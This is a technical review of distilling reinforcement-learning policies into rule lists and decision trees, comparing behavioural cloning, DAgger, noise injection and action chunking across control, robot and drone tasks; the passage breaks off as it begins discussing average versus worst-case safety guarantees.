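LunarLander is a simulated task in which a policy fires a small spacecraft's engines to land it gently. The state has eight numbers, and the policy chooses among four actions. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) took networks trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, and distilled each into a program in the logic language Prolog.

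Each program is an ordered list of rules, and the first rule whose conditions hold sets the action. Each condition compares one input with a threshold. For example, one rule from another task applies positive torque if one joint's speed is at least 0.148 and the other's is below −0.022. The possible thresholds for an input are the boundaries that divide the teacher's recorded values of it into B groups of equal size, so a larger B allows finer rules. With B = 2 the only threshold is the median, and with B = 12 there are 11 thresholds.

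The lists made by behavioural cloning crashed at every setting from B = 2 to B = 12, and hardly any runs landed successfully. Their returns lay between −467 and −240, compared with 221 for the teachers. Yet their agreement with the teachers on held-out teacher states, the usual measure of how well a copy matches its teacher, rose with B.

Lists trained with DAgger returned −201 at B = 2, had positive returns from B = 6 and reached 155 at B = 12, which was 66 points below the teacher. No cloned list did better than −240 at any setting, so at B = 12 DAgger improved on cloning by at least 395 points with the same kind of list.

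Garrido-Merchán ran the same comparison on two easier tasks. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and earns a point per step for up to 500 steps. In Acrobot, it swings a two-link pendulum until the tip is high enough, and loses a point per step until then. Each of these tasks had 15 separately trained teachers, and LunarLander had five. Every list ran from the same 300 starting conditions as its teacher. The returns in the table are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the scores.

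| Task | Teacher's return | DAgger list, B = 2 | DAgger list, B = 12 | Fidelity at B = 12 | Cloned lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 221 | −201 | 155 | about 78% | −467 to −240 |
| CartPole | 489.8 | about 210 | 479.6 | above 95% | worse than DAgger at every B |
| Acrobot | −84.3 | −87.2 | −84.7 | above 95% | nearly the same as DAgger |

Garrido-Merchán attributes the small difference on Acrobot to the task being self-correcting. A badly timed push delays the swing, but the controller can try again on the next one. In the terms of the proofs, Acrobot has good recoverability. A lander falling too fast near the ground, by contrast, has very little time to recover.

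### How little a fidelity score predicts

The CartPole list at B = 2 has nine rules and, like a textbook controller, pushes towards the side where the pole is tipping. It agreed with the network on about 90% of held-out states but balanced the pole for only about 210 steps, 43% of the teacher's score. DAgger had trained the list on states the list itself reached, so behavioural cloning did not cause the low score.

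On DoorKey, a grid game in which the player fetches a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal, a rule list with almost the same fidelity did well. It agreed with its teacher on 90.7% of held-out states and scored 0.950, against the teacher's 0.966. Decision trees with the same inputs reached about 98.7% fidelity and scored 0.968 and 0.969. Garrido-Merchán then moved all of them from the 8 × 8 grid to a 16 × 16 one without retraining. The rule list scored 0.988 and the trees 0.968 and 0.979, so the trees' higher fidelity gave them no advantage on the larger grid. One of the list's inputs gives the next move on a shortest path to a named object, so the list could reach the goal efficiently without matching all of its teacher's moves.

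For the same reason, a fidelity score is hard to interpret without a closed-loop test. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, distilled a network that reconfigures an electricity grid. Their 100-leaf tree matched the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states, whereas a forest of 100 trees, averaging 954 leaves each, matched it in only 63.3%. Making the surrogate larger did not automatically make it more faithful. But the LunarLander list that scored 155 against 221 had roughly the same fidelity as the single tree, and whether a similar shortfall would matter on a power grid depends on the states in which the tree and the network disagree.

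### Rule lists against trees

Garrido-Merchán also compared the rule lists with trees on CartPole and Acrobot, using DAgger for all of them. The trees came from plain CART and from VIPER's cost-weighted version of it. Averaged over the settings of B, the CART trees beat the lists by 78.5 points on CartPole and the VIPER trees beat them by 76.2. On Acrobot the margins were smaller, at 15.0 and 14.0. The lists did not outscore the trees for any of the 15 teachers on Acrobot, and the confidence intervals exclude zero, although Garrido-Merchán calls the comparison a match in the results table.

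The lists' thresholds came from a fixed grid, while CART chose its own, which might explain the difference. To test this, Garrido-Merchán gave the lists the thresholds that a tree would choose. On CartPole, their return fell by a further 47.6 points on average, so threshold placement did not cause the lists' shortfall there. On Acrobot, it rose by 19.0, about the size of the original shortfall, so threshold placement is harder to rule out for that task. Garrido-Merchán prefers the explanation that a tree can reuse one test for many leaves, while an ordered list has to repeat the condition in each rule.

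VIPER's weighting made almost no difference here, since its trees finished within about two points of the plain CART trees. But this is weak evidence against the weighting. PPO teachers provide no Q values, so Garrido-Merchán substituted the gap between the network's two highest action scores, which need not reflect how harmful a mistake would be.

### Forty thousand distilled policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, ran a much broader comparison. They distilled trained networks from a public collection into about 40,000 smaller surrogate policies. The surrogates were linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, and very small neural networks. The trees came in five sizes, from 4 to 128 nodes. They ran each surrogate 100 times and rescaled its average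 return so that a random policy scored 0 and the teacher scored 1.

About 35,000 of the policies were for eight classic control tasks, including CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander. DAgger did better than behavioural cloning on these tasks, and the surrogates almost always matched their teachers.

Another 5,000 were for four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: a swimmer, a hopper, a two-legged walker and HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot. DAgger was again the best method, but its surrogates performed worse than the teachers on average.

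The remaining 400 were for four Atari games, in which the policies received the positions of objects instead of the screen image. Q-DAgger, the weighted method on which VIPER is based, did better than plain DAgger in these games, although its surrogates also fell short of the teachers on average. Some surrogates reached the target score in Pong, where the state has 20 numbers, but none did in Seaquest, where it has 180.

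In these experiments, behavioural cloning and DAgger used the same total number of labelled states, either 50,000 or 100,000. DAgger's advantage therefore came from which states the teacher labelled, not from extra labels. Kohler and colleagues kept the last surrogate from each DAgger run, although the theorem guarantees only that some surrogate in the sequence is good. The good results on classic control suggest that keeping the last one is often safe.

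Kohler and colleagues' comparison omits cloning on the Atari games and Q-DAgger on the MuJoCo robots, whose teachers output continuous actions. It also averages each method's results over both very small and larger surrogates. The shortfalls on MuJoCo and Atari could therefore come from states still missing from the data, or from 4-node trees too small to control a walking robot.

### VIPER's trees in 2018 and 2026

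Bastani and colleagues introduced VIPER in 2018 and tested it mainly on Atari Pong, using a few numbers to describe the ball and the paddle as the state. The teacher was a deep Q-network, which provides Q values, and it won every point in 50 test games, for a return of 21. Plain DAgger and VIPER both produced trees that matched this score but differed greatly in size.

| Return in Pong | Nodes in the smallest VIPER tree | Nodes in the smallest DAgger tree |
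|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 (perfect) | 769 | 7,967 |

Bastani and colleagues think the likely reason is that VIPER prioritizes accuracy in critical states. In Pong, the paddle's position hardly matters while the ball is moving away, so a tree that copies the network's every move then wastes nodes. Together with the Atari results of Kohler and colleagues, this is the best evidence that it helps to weight states by how much a mistake in them matters.

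They also distilled a HalfCheetah network into a tree with 9,757 nodes, which scored 4,014 compared with the network's 4,189. So a tree can nearly match a network's score on a robot with continuous actions, but this one was far too large for a person to read.

Later experiments with smaller trees found larger gaps. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) used VIPER as a baseline in *DiPRL*, whose method trains a short program directly by reinforcement learning, without copying a teacher. They limited trees and programs to a depth of 6, so each tree had at most 64 leaves. Each result averages three training runs, with 30 test episodes per run.

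| Task | PPO teacher | VIPER tree | Program trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −62.6 | −67.8 | −79.9 |
| MountainCar | −98.6 | −97.1 | −110.8 |
| DoorKey | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| LunarLander | 283 | 164 | 260 |

The VIPER trees matched or nearly matched their teachers on the first three tasks, where they also did at least as well as the directly trained programs. On LunarLander they scored 119 points below the teacher, and their results varied widely (standard deviation 54 across the three training runs). On DoorKey they scored over 40% below the teacher.

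A distilled controller can also outperform its teacher. In a task where a four-legged robot walks to a random goal, Hu and colleagues' teacher scored 174 and the tree distilled from it scored 329. The teacher was weak, so copying it exactly was not the best way to score well.

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) reports a similar surprise on LunarLander, where a tree did much better than its teacher, perhaps because the teacher had overfitted. The paper's trees could have up to 1,024 leaves. They performed about as well as their teachers in most environments but far worse on HalfCheetah and the two-legged walker, probably because they had too few leaves. The HalfCheetah tree that Bastani and colleagues built fits this explanation, since its 9,757 nodes include 4,879 leaves, nearly five times that limit. But the two studies used different teachers, so confirming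 the explanation would require varying the number of leaves for a single teacher.

### Covariate shift or too small a surrogate

When a surrogate does worse than its teacher, the two most likely causes are covariate shift and a surrogate too small to represent the teacher's rule. An engineer needs to know which it is, because DAgger can help with covariate shift but cannot increase the surrogate's capacity.

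An experimenter can test for covariate shift by keeping the teacher and the type of surrogate fixed and changing only where the training states come from. Garrido-Merchán did this when comparing cloning with DAgger, as did Kohler and colleagues. In LunarLander at B = 12, most of the gap disappeared when the data came from the list's own runs, so covariate shift caused most of it. At B = 2, the list crashed even with DAgger, so better data were not enough for such coarse rules.

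The 66 points that remained at B = 12 are harder to explain. Garrido-Merchán attributes them to rules that test one input at a time, which can only follow a boundary between two actions in steps if it is slanted relative to the input axes. Garrido-Merchán proves that the number of grid cells along the boundary grows as B^(d−1), where d is the number of inputs. Ignoring constant factors, at B = 12 that is about 1,700 cells for CartPole's four inputs and 36 million for LunarLander's eight, but the LunarLander list had only about 300 rules. This explanation is plausible, but the thresholds came from values in the teacher's runs, so the list may have had few thresholds in the ranges that matter when a landing is going wrong. Some of the remaining gap could therefore be due to covariate shift.

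Experimenters can test the effect of tree size more directly when the task is small enough for a solver. Vos and Verwer compared their solver's depth-3 trees with VIPER's, and also built trees of unlimited size that copied the optimal teacher exactly. The three tasks below are scored from 0 (random) to 1 (optimal). In each, the solver proved that no depth-3 tree could do better than the one it found.

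| Task | Exact copy, any size | Best depth-3 tree | VIPER's depth-3 tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 4 × 4 grid | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| FrozenLake, 8 × 8 grid | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| XOR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

The difference between the first two columns is the loss due to the size limit, and it is never more than 0.05. The difference between the last two is the loss due to how VIPER trained the tree, and it is much larger. Covariate shift in the usual sense can't explain this larger loss, because VIPER trains on the states its own trees visit. CART failed to find the good tree in XOR, and VIPER can waste leaves on the teacher's routes in FrozenLake. A third possible cause of loss is therefore a training method that makes poor use of a surrogate that is large enough.

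Vos and Verwer's solver proved its tree optimal in seven of 13 tasks but ran out of time on larger ones. In one of these, a game where a tiger chases an antelope, VIPER scored −0.10 and the solver's tree scored 0.52. At least 0.62 of VIPER's shortfall from a score of 1 is therefore due to its training, but the remaining 0.48 may be due to the limit on tree size or to the solver's unfinished search.

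Another approach is to remove covariate shift by recording the teacher's action in every reachable state. Garrido-Merchán did this in a key-and-door game with only 16,944 such states, so the program could not reach a state that was missing from the data. With well-trained teachers, six rules were enough to get the best possible return, 0.812, in all 15 runs. The programs disagreed with their teachers in about 5% of states, weighted by how often the teacher visited each one, but their return was 0.07 higher. At that disagreement rate, a T²ε-type bound allows a difference in return of about 990.

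When Garrido-Merchán stopped the teachers' training early, the distilled programs averaged a return of only 0.603. A search then edited the rules, keeping a change only if it raised the exact return. It reached 0.812 in 14 of 15 runs, after one or two edits in the runs that needed any, while average disagreement with the teacher rose from 29% to 32%. The low scores were mainly due to the teacher. Covariate shift does not explain them, since the data were complete, and neither does the size of the program, since a slightly different list of rules was optimal.

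The gaps that Hu and colleagues report can't be divided up in this way, because their paper gives no fidelity scores and no comparison with cloning. Their directly trained programs show that a short program can do well on LunarLander and DoorKey. But each test in those programs can combine all the inputs, while a VIPER tree tests one input at a time, so a depth limit of 6 is much stricter for a VIPER tree than for a program. In CartPole, a single combined test scored the full 500, whereas Garrido-Merchán's list of nine rules, which test inputs separately, scored about 210.

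For DoorKey, the choice of inputs may matter most. When Garrido-Merchán's trees received the coordinates of the player and the objects, they had over 350 leaves but scored only 0.612 (CART) and 0.505 (VIPER) on their training grid. With the same teachers and fitting algorithms, trees whose inputs described where things were relative to the player scored 0.968 and 0.969 with fewer than 20 leaves. Hu and colleagues' result of 0.55 lies between the two coordinate scores, but this may be a coincidence because they used a smaller grid.

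Larger trees are also harder to read in practice. Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees have about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. A program can still check trees this large path by path, so an engineer who wants verification rather than readability can use more than eight or 64 leaves and avoid much of the loss that comes with those limits.

### What average return leaves out

Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project, distilled a network into a decision tree of depth 7. The network balances a pole on a cart by applying a continuously variable force to the cart, while each leaf of the tree holds a constant force. They added random noise to the network's actions while recording the training data, so that the data would include examples of recovery. They also gave the tree an extra input combining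 the pole's angle and rotation speed, so that a single split could follow a slanted boundary.

The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs, matching its teacher's perfect return. But the teacher held the pole almost still, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and right and kept the pole swinging between two angles. The swinging did not lower the tree's return, because the reward was one point for every step the pole stayed up, but Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such switching could wear out real hardware. One would expect this behaviour from a tree with constant leaves, which can usually hold an unstable plant only within a band around its target.

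The paper puts the size of the swinging at about 0.5 radians either way, but a run is supposed to end if the pole tilts by more than 0.21, so one of the figures must be wrong. It also describes the 50 runs as mathematical proof that the motion stays bounded, but no set of sample runs can prove that. The experiment didn't include a tree trained without the noise, so it can't show how much the noise helped.

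Bastani and colleagues found a similar problem in their pole-balancing test. Their tree achieved the full return of 200, but neither the tree nor the network it copied was stable in the control-theory sense of settling at the target. The reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height.

An average can also hide failures that the reward does count. Garrido-Merchán's coarsest Acrobot list returned −87.2 on average, within three points of its teacher, yet about 13% of its runs did not count as successes. The interquartile mean, which Kohler and colleagues also use, hides more because it leaves out the lowest quarter of the scores. That is reasonable for deciding which method usually works best, since one unlucky training run does not distort the comparison, but the surrogates it leaves out may be the ones that crash.

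The length of the test matters too. Bastani and colleagues ended their pole-balancing runs at 200 steps, while Garrido-Merchán's lasted up to 500. The nine-rule CartPole list kept the pole up for about 210 steps on average, so a 200-step test could have missed much of its weakness.

A return estimated from sampled games reflects only the starting states that were sampled. Bastani and colleagues distilled a 31-node tree for a simplified version of Pong, and it played perfectly in their test games. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball.

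## Experiments on robots and drones, and the theory they test

In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a neural network to fly a simulated quadrotor between waypoints among trees. The training used behavioural cloning on about 5.5 million frames of flights by a teacher, a planning program that was given the position of every tree. The network instead received colour and depth images from a camera, readings of the drone's own motion and the position of the next waypoint, which is far more input than the four numbers a pole-balancing policy uses.

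For each frame, the surrogate picks a type of manoeuvre and a velocity. On 5,000 held-out frames from the teacher's flights, it picked the teacher's manoeuvre 98.0% of the time, and its velocity was typically off by 0.02 metres per second. It then flew 60 missions and completed none. About half ended in a crash, and the rest ran out of time. Two other cloned versions also failed all 60.

Lee also compared the cloned policy with the teacher on frames from flights by the policy that the first round of DAgger produced. On these frames, the cloned policy picked the teacher's manoeuvre only 56.8% of the time, and in 22.2% of them its velocity pointed more than 45 degrees away from the teacher's. The cloned policy did not fly those missions, so 56.8% is only a rough guide to how often it agrees with the teacher in the states it reaches when it flies.

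### A policy that repeats itself

Covariate shift explains only part of this failure. The surrogate's inputs included the last velocity command sent to the drone. Lee tested how much the surrogate relied on this input by replacing one input at a time with its value from another frame. Swapping the last command typically changed the surrogate's new command by 0.85 metres per second and brought it to within 0.31 metres per second of the teacher's action in the other frame. Swapping the camera image or the waypoint changed the new command by only 0.01 metres per second. On the teacher's data, the surrogate mostly repeated the previous command and hardly responded to the trees.

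The teacher flies smoothly, so each command is within about 0.02 metres per second of the one before, and a surrogate that repeats the previous command scores almost perfectly on recorded flights. But in closed loop the surrogate repeats its own commands, including the wrong ones, and nothing corrects the drift. A car that brakes once by mistake at a yellow light and then keeps braking has the same problem.

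This cause differs from covariate shift. In the offset plant, the data contained no off-centre states, so no method could have learned the correction from it. Lee's data contained trees and the teacher's swerves around them, but a much simpler rule fitted the data almost as well. The two causes reinforce each other, because this shortcut is harmless until the surrogate's commands replace the teacher's.

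Removing the last command from the inputs did not help, because the surrogate then copied the drone's measured velocity, which carries nearly the same information. When Lee withheld both inputs in a later version, the surrogate responded to the image and the waypoint, but it fitted the teacher poorly and agreed with it on the manoeuvre in only 78.3% of teacher frames.

### What DAgger changed

Lee ran three rounds of DAgger with 201 missions each. The planner labelled every state and took over whenever a safety check failed, so the surrogate flew about half of the first round and just under two thirds of the later rounds. Each new policy then flew test missions without help.

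| Training data | Missions completed alone |
|---|---|
| Teacher's flights only | 0 of 60 |
| Plus round 1 | 38 of 180 (21.1%) |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 23 of 180 (12.8%) |
| Plus rounds 1 to 3, four versions | 20 to 28 of 180 (11.1% to 15.6%) |

The first round produced the first successes, and no later policy did better. The four versions in the last row were attempts to stop the copying, for instance by randomly hiding the motion inputs during training or by giving more weight to frames where the teacher's command changes. The typical velocity error on the states the learned policies reached stayed near 0.5 metres per second across rounds. Lee trained each version only once, so the drop after round 1 may be partly due to chance in training.

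The success rate in supervised flights was a misleading measure of progress. With the planner ready to take over, it rose from 73.6% in round 1 of data collection to 94.0% in round 3, but the policies flying alone got no better.

DAgger may also have stalled because the teacher used information that was missing from the surrogate's input. The teacher's command pointed outside the camera's view, or to where the depth reading was invalid, in 3.7% of frames from the teacher's own flights and 34% of frames from the first DAgger policy's flights. If a correction depends on a tree behind the drone, the surrogate cannot learn it from more labels, because its input does not include the tree. In Spencer and colleagues' terms, the surrogate's policy class did not contain the teacher.

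A hand-written safety layer helped more than further training. It keeps obstacles in memory for 15 seconds, overrides dangerous commands and backs away along the path already flown. With this layer, the policy from round 1 completed 52.2% of missions instead of 21.1%, and its crash rate fell from 72.2% to 22.2%. Some of the avoided crashes became timeouts, which rose from 2.8% to 23.3%. Lee offers no formal guarantee for the layer.

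### Disturbing the teacher

DAgger needs new runs and new labels after every retraining. *Noise injection* gets examples of recovery in a single round by making the teacher itself go slightly wrong:

1. Query the teacher in the current state and record its action as the label.
2. Add a small random push to that action and execute the result.
3. Query the teacher again in the state that follows, where its action includes a correction for the push.
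4. At the end, fit the surrogate once to these disturbed runs and some undisturbed ones.

The label has to be the clean action, because the surrogate should not copy the push. When Zhang and colleagues instead recorded the disturbed actions on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the surrogate performed very badly with large pushes. With clean labels, pushes of the same size improved it.

Laskey and colleagues brought noise injection into modern imitation learning with DART in 2017. DART shapes its noise according to the current surrogate, so it still alternates between training and data collection. The version that Zhang and colleagues analyse uses noise of the same strength in every direction and never runs the surrogate.

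In the offset plant, the teacher's runs stay at y = 0. If each action gets a random push of up to 0.5 in either direction, the next offset is 0.5y plus the push, and the offsets spread between −1 and 1. DAgger needed two rounds to cover about the same range.

With many state variables, random pushes might seem a wasteful way to explore. They are efficient here because the surrogate's mistakes also enter the plant through its actions. Close to the teacher's run, a deviation in the state follows approximately

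next deviation = M × deviation + B × push,

where the matrix M describes the plant with the teacher in control and B describes how actions move the state. The same equation applies whether the push is deliberate noise or an error by the surrogate. If the teacher's loop shrinks deviations in one direction by only a tenth per step, and in another by nine tenths, equal pushes spread the data 2.3 times as widely in the first direction as in the second. The first direction is also the one in which the surrogate's errors would build up. In directions where errors die out quickly the data are thin, but the surrogate can afford to be less accurate there.

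Zhang and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem. If the teacher's loop is incrementally stable, the plant and both policies are smooth, and the noise strength σ is not too large, then the squared distance between the surrogate's run and the teacher's, summed over T steps, is at most of the order of

(T/σ²) × (squared imitation error on the mixed data).

The plant need not be stable by itself. This does not contradict the exponential lower bound for unstable plants, because that bound assumes undisturbed teacher runs.

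The undisturbed runs in the mixture matter too. Zhang and colleagues describe a plant whose next state is x + u and a teacher that applies −x, which takes the state to zero in one step and keeps it there. Under noise, the next state equals the random push. When the state has many dimensions, almost all random pushes have nearly the same length, so the data form a shell around zero with almost nothing in the middle. A surrogate could fit all of these data and still be wrong at zero, an error that a single undisturbed run would reveal because the teacher spends nearly all of that run there.

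Zhang and colleagues used learning curves to compare noise injection with DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah and on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure. The teachers were trained networks, and each run lasted 300 steps. All methods had the same number of teacher runs, which DAgger and DART spread over five rounds. On HalfCheetah, strong enough noise did about as well as the two interactive methods. On Humanoid it was more reliable than either, because early surrogates produced poor runs for DAgger to label and DART sometimes shaped its noise too aggressively. These results show that a single round of data collection can be enough, at least when the surrogate is a flexible network.

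### Committing to several actions at once

Unlike noise injection, which changes the data, *action chunking* changes the policy so that it observes the state once, plans several actions and executes them before observing again. Nearly all recent robot policies trained on human demonstrations do this, although it seems to contradict the basic control principle of using feedback as often as possible.

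Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking can help when the plant is incrementally stable without any feedback. In such a plant, the surrogate's reactions may push the state away faster than the plant brings it back. Chunking makes the surrogate react less often, which gives the plant time to reduce the deviation.

A short calculation shows the effect. Suppose that two runs are a distance d apart when a chunk of ℓ actions begins, and that the plant shrinks differences by a factor ρ at each step. By the end of the chunk, the plant alone has reduced the distance to ρ^ℓ d. The planned actions also differ between the runs, because the policy started from different states. If the action changes at most L times as fast as the state, and the policy plans as though differences shrink by ρ per step, the differing actions add at most Lℓρ^(ℓ−1)d. Each chunk therefore multiplies the distance by at most

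ρ^ℓ + Lℓρ^(ℓ−1).

With ρ = 0.5 and L = 1, this factor is 1.5 for single actions and 0.56 for chunks of four. Over 20 steps, the limit on the distance grows about 3,300-fold with single actions and shrinks to about 6% of its starting value with chunks of four.

In the full theorem, the required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the stability and steepness constants. With chunks of that length, the squared distance between surrogate and teacher, summed over the run, is at most a constant times the on-teacher error, however long the run is. The policy has to execute the whole chunk before replanning, since planning ten actions and replanning after the first gives no protection. Lee's drone policy also planned chunks of velocities, but it replanned at every camera frame.

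If the plant is unstable, chunking makes compounding error worse. The offset plant multiplies any offset by 1.2 per step, so an error at the start of a ten-step chunk grows to about six times its size before the policy receives its next observation. Robot arms often meet the stability condition because of their low-level controllers.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. On Tool Hang, a high-precision insertion task for a robot arm under position control, they trained imitation policies on 100 runs of a deterministic network that saw the full state. Executing somewhat longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply, until the chunks became so long that the arm went too long without new observations. On HalfCheetah, which has no stabilising low-level controller, chunking ruined performance.

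### Why chunking works: a dispute

Three papers from 2026 question whether stability is the main reason that chunking helps in practice. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares chunking with a *delayed* policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so if chunking helped because it reduces the number of decisions, a delay should not help.

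In theory, a delay helps as much as chunking. Lazzati and colleagues consider deterministic plants in which differences between states may persist but cannot grow by themselves. Over T steps, an ordinary cloned policy's cost can then exceed the teacher's by the order of 2^T ε, where ε is an average distance between actions. For either chunks of k actions or a delay of k steps, they prove a bound of the order of (k + 1)^(T/k) ε. With T = 20 and k = 5, the growth factor falls from about a million to about 1,300. Both methods help because the policy acts on older states, which have had less time to drift and so look more like the training data. The bound assumes that the policy can predict the teacher's actions k steps ahead.

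Their experiments used two sets of simulated robot-arm tasks with human demonstrations. Libero-90 has 90 tasks, such as opening a drawer, with 50 demonstrations each. The other four tasks in the table come from the Robomimic benchmark. The numbers are success rates in percent, using the best chunk length or delay for each method.

| Task | One action at a time | Chunked | Delayed | Random delay |
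|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90 a fixed delay did better than chunking. The bound's condition seemed to hold there, because the trained network predicted the demonstrators' actions more accurately from an observation several steps old than from the current one, with the best accuracy at about 10 steps. Lazzati and colleagues take this as a sign that people act partly from memory, since a memoryless demonstrator's actions should be easiest to predict from the current observation. On the Robomimic tasks a fixed delay captured only part of the gain, and on Tool Hang it fell 24 points short. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to what they call implicit ensembling, in which a chunked network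 acts like several predictors in one because it learns to predict each action from the current observation, from the one before it, and so on. To test this, they ran the same network with a delay chosen at random at every step, which recovered most of the missing performance. The pattern was the same on three tasks with a real robot arm, each with 50 demonstrations and 50 test runs per method.

Averaging several predictors improves accuracy for reasons mostly unrelated to compounding error. When Lazzati and colleagues trained several chunked networks separately and combined them, success on Transport rose from 12.6% to 41.5%.

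Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, attribute the benefit of executing actions in chunks mainly to the demonstrators' memory. A person may pause for a second to check a grip before pulling. A policy that receives only the last two images has no record of how long it has been waiting, so it may wait for ever. If it commits to a long enough chunk, that chunk can include both the pause and the pull.

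Zeng and colleagues tested this by changing the demonstrator and keeping everything else fixed. The surrogates took two images as input, planned 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them before receiving new images. On four simulated tasks, surrogates trained on human demonstrations did best when they executed an intermediate number of actions. When the demonstrations came from a memoryless program or network, executing one action at a time was best on every task. Zeng and colleagues then added hidden pauses and repeated alignment moves to the memoryless program on a furniture-assembly task, and executing more actions at a time was again better.

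Giving the policy a longer memory reversed the effect of executing more actions at a time. In one real-robot task, two arms had to tip exactly one pill out of a bottle. With two images as input, the policy succeeded in 50% of trials when it executed two actions at a time and in 75% when it executed eight. With eight images, it succeeded in 90% of trials when it executed two actions at a time and in 60% when it executed eight. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the simulated tasks showed the same pattern.

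Compounding error had some effect in these experiments. On the furniture task with only 100 demonstrations, even the surrogate of the memoryless program did best when it executed four actions at a time. With 200 or more demonstrations, that advantage disappeared. Three rounds of a DAgger variant in which a person chooses when to step in, with 40 corrections per round, shifted the best number of actions slightly for the memoryless program and not noticeably for the one with memory. Zeng and colleagues ran these two tests only on the furniture task.

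Their results conflict with the Tool Hang experiment of Zhang and colleagues, where chunking helped although the teacher was a memoryless network. Zeng and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that 100 runs were too few, which agrees with their own finding. The second is that the teacher succeeded only about 70% of the time, and discarding its failed runs made the remaining data depend on history. The second explanation is weak because the teacher was deterministic and saw the full state, so discarding runs changes which states appear in the data but not the teacher's action in any of them.

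The amount of data might also explain a disagreement between the two newer papers. Across the Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little relation between how much a demonstrator's actions depended on the past and how much chunking helped. They had 50 demonstrations per task, while Zeng and colleagues saw compounding error become minor at 200.

### Measuring how errors spread

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the theorem's condition directly on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. At many states, Goyal disturbed one action by about a trained policy's typical error, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and tracked the distance from the undisturbed run over 24 steps. A state counted as stable if the distance at least halved over those steps, unstable if it at least doubled, and unresolved if it did neither or if the result was too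 uncertain after eight repetitions.

Across tasks and sources of states, 0% to 5.5% of states were stable and 3.2% to 31.3% were unstable. Most were unresolved, usually because the distance had changed too little. The distance typically grew quickly at first and then levelled off. Over the first 8 steps alone, it grew fast enough to label 40% to 85% of states unstable.

Incremental stability allows the difference between two trajectories to grow at first, but the difference must eventually fade, and Goyal saw little sign of this over 24 steps. On Tool Hang, 1.4% of the states in the demonstrations were stable and 31.3% were unstable, yet Lazzati and colleagues found that chunking raised the success rate there from 28% to 75%. That gain is therefore unlikely to be due mainly to a plant that quickly absorbs errors. These results don't contradict the theorem, which applies only when its stability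 condition holds.

Goyal repeated the test with trained policies that got more frequent feedback by replanning at every step. Replanning often stopped errors from growing but seldom reduced them. The policies trained for individual tasks had learned from demonstrations without added noise, and Goyal concludes that a policy has to learn to recover from disturbed states.

### Lessons for distilling a network

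In most of these experiments the controller imitates a person or a planner, so the results don't apply directly to a tree that copies a network. The explanation based on memory doesn't apply when the teacher is memoryless. The closest test is Zeng and colleagues' task, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place. The surrogate learned from 300 runs of a teacher network trained by reinforcement learning, and it worked best when it executed one action at a time. An engineer with a simulator can usually record far more than 300 runs.

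Chunking also makes it harder to keep a tree small. With five possible actions and chunks of four, each leaf must specify one of 625 sequences instead of one of five actions. Combining many surrogates, as Lazzati and colleagues did, gives up the small size altogether. Regardless of tree size, chunking would be dangerous for an unstable plant such as a balancing robot.

The copying problem is easier to handle in distillation. If the network does not use its previous action as an input, the tree does not need it either. Velocity usually has to remain an input, but the engineer can take a recorded state, replace its velocity with one from another state, and run the network on the result to get an action. Adding these state-action pairs to the data breaks the correlation between current velocity and next action that let the tree fit the data by copying. Lee could not vary the drone's inputs so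 freely, because a planner's output depends on the whole scene.

Noise injection suits distillation particularly well because the expert is a network. A human driver would object to random jerks of the steering wheel, but a network in a simulator can easily be made to recover from them thousands of times, and the clean label is its output before the noise is added. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not cover trees with constant leaves, because they are not smooth, but the disturbed runs still contain the corrections missing from behavioural cloning data.

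The noise should be considerably larger than the errors the tree is likely to make, because random pushes partly cancel out, while a tree can make the same error for many steps in a row. In the offset plant with the teacher's damping, a constant error of size e moves the vehicle to an offset of 2e. Random pushes of up to e in either direction give offsets with a standard deviation of two thirds of e, so 2e is three standard deviations out, where there are hardly any data. Pushes three times as large would put that offset at one standard deviation, well inside the range the tree has learned. DAgger doesn't require choosing a noise level, because it labels the states that the tree's own errors lead to.

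## Why low average error and clean test runs do not prove safety

DAgger and noise injection both bring the training data closer to the states the surrogate will reach, and a surrogate trained either way may pass every test run. Passing them does not provide a *worst-case safety guarantee*, which is a proof that no run from any allowed start, under any allowed disturbance, reaches an unsafe state. DAgger's theorem does not provide one either, because, like the cloning bounds, it limits only an average.

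### Averages and worst cases

Suppose a run costs 1 if it reaches an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. The two kinds of claim are then:

- **Average:** over random starts and random disturbances, the expected cost of a run is at most B.
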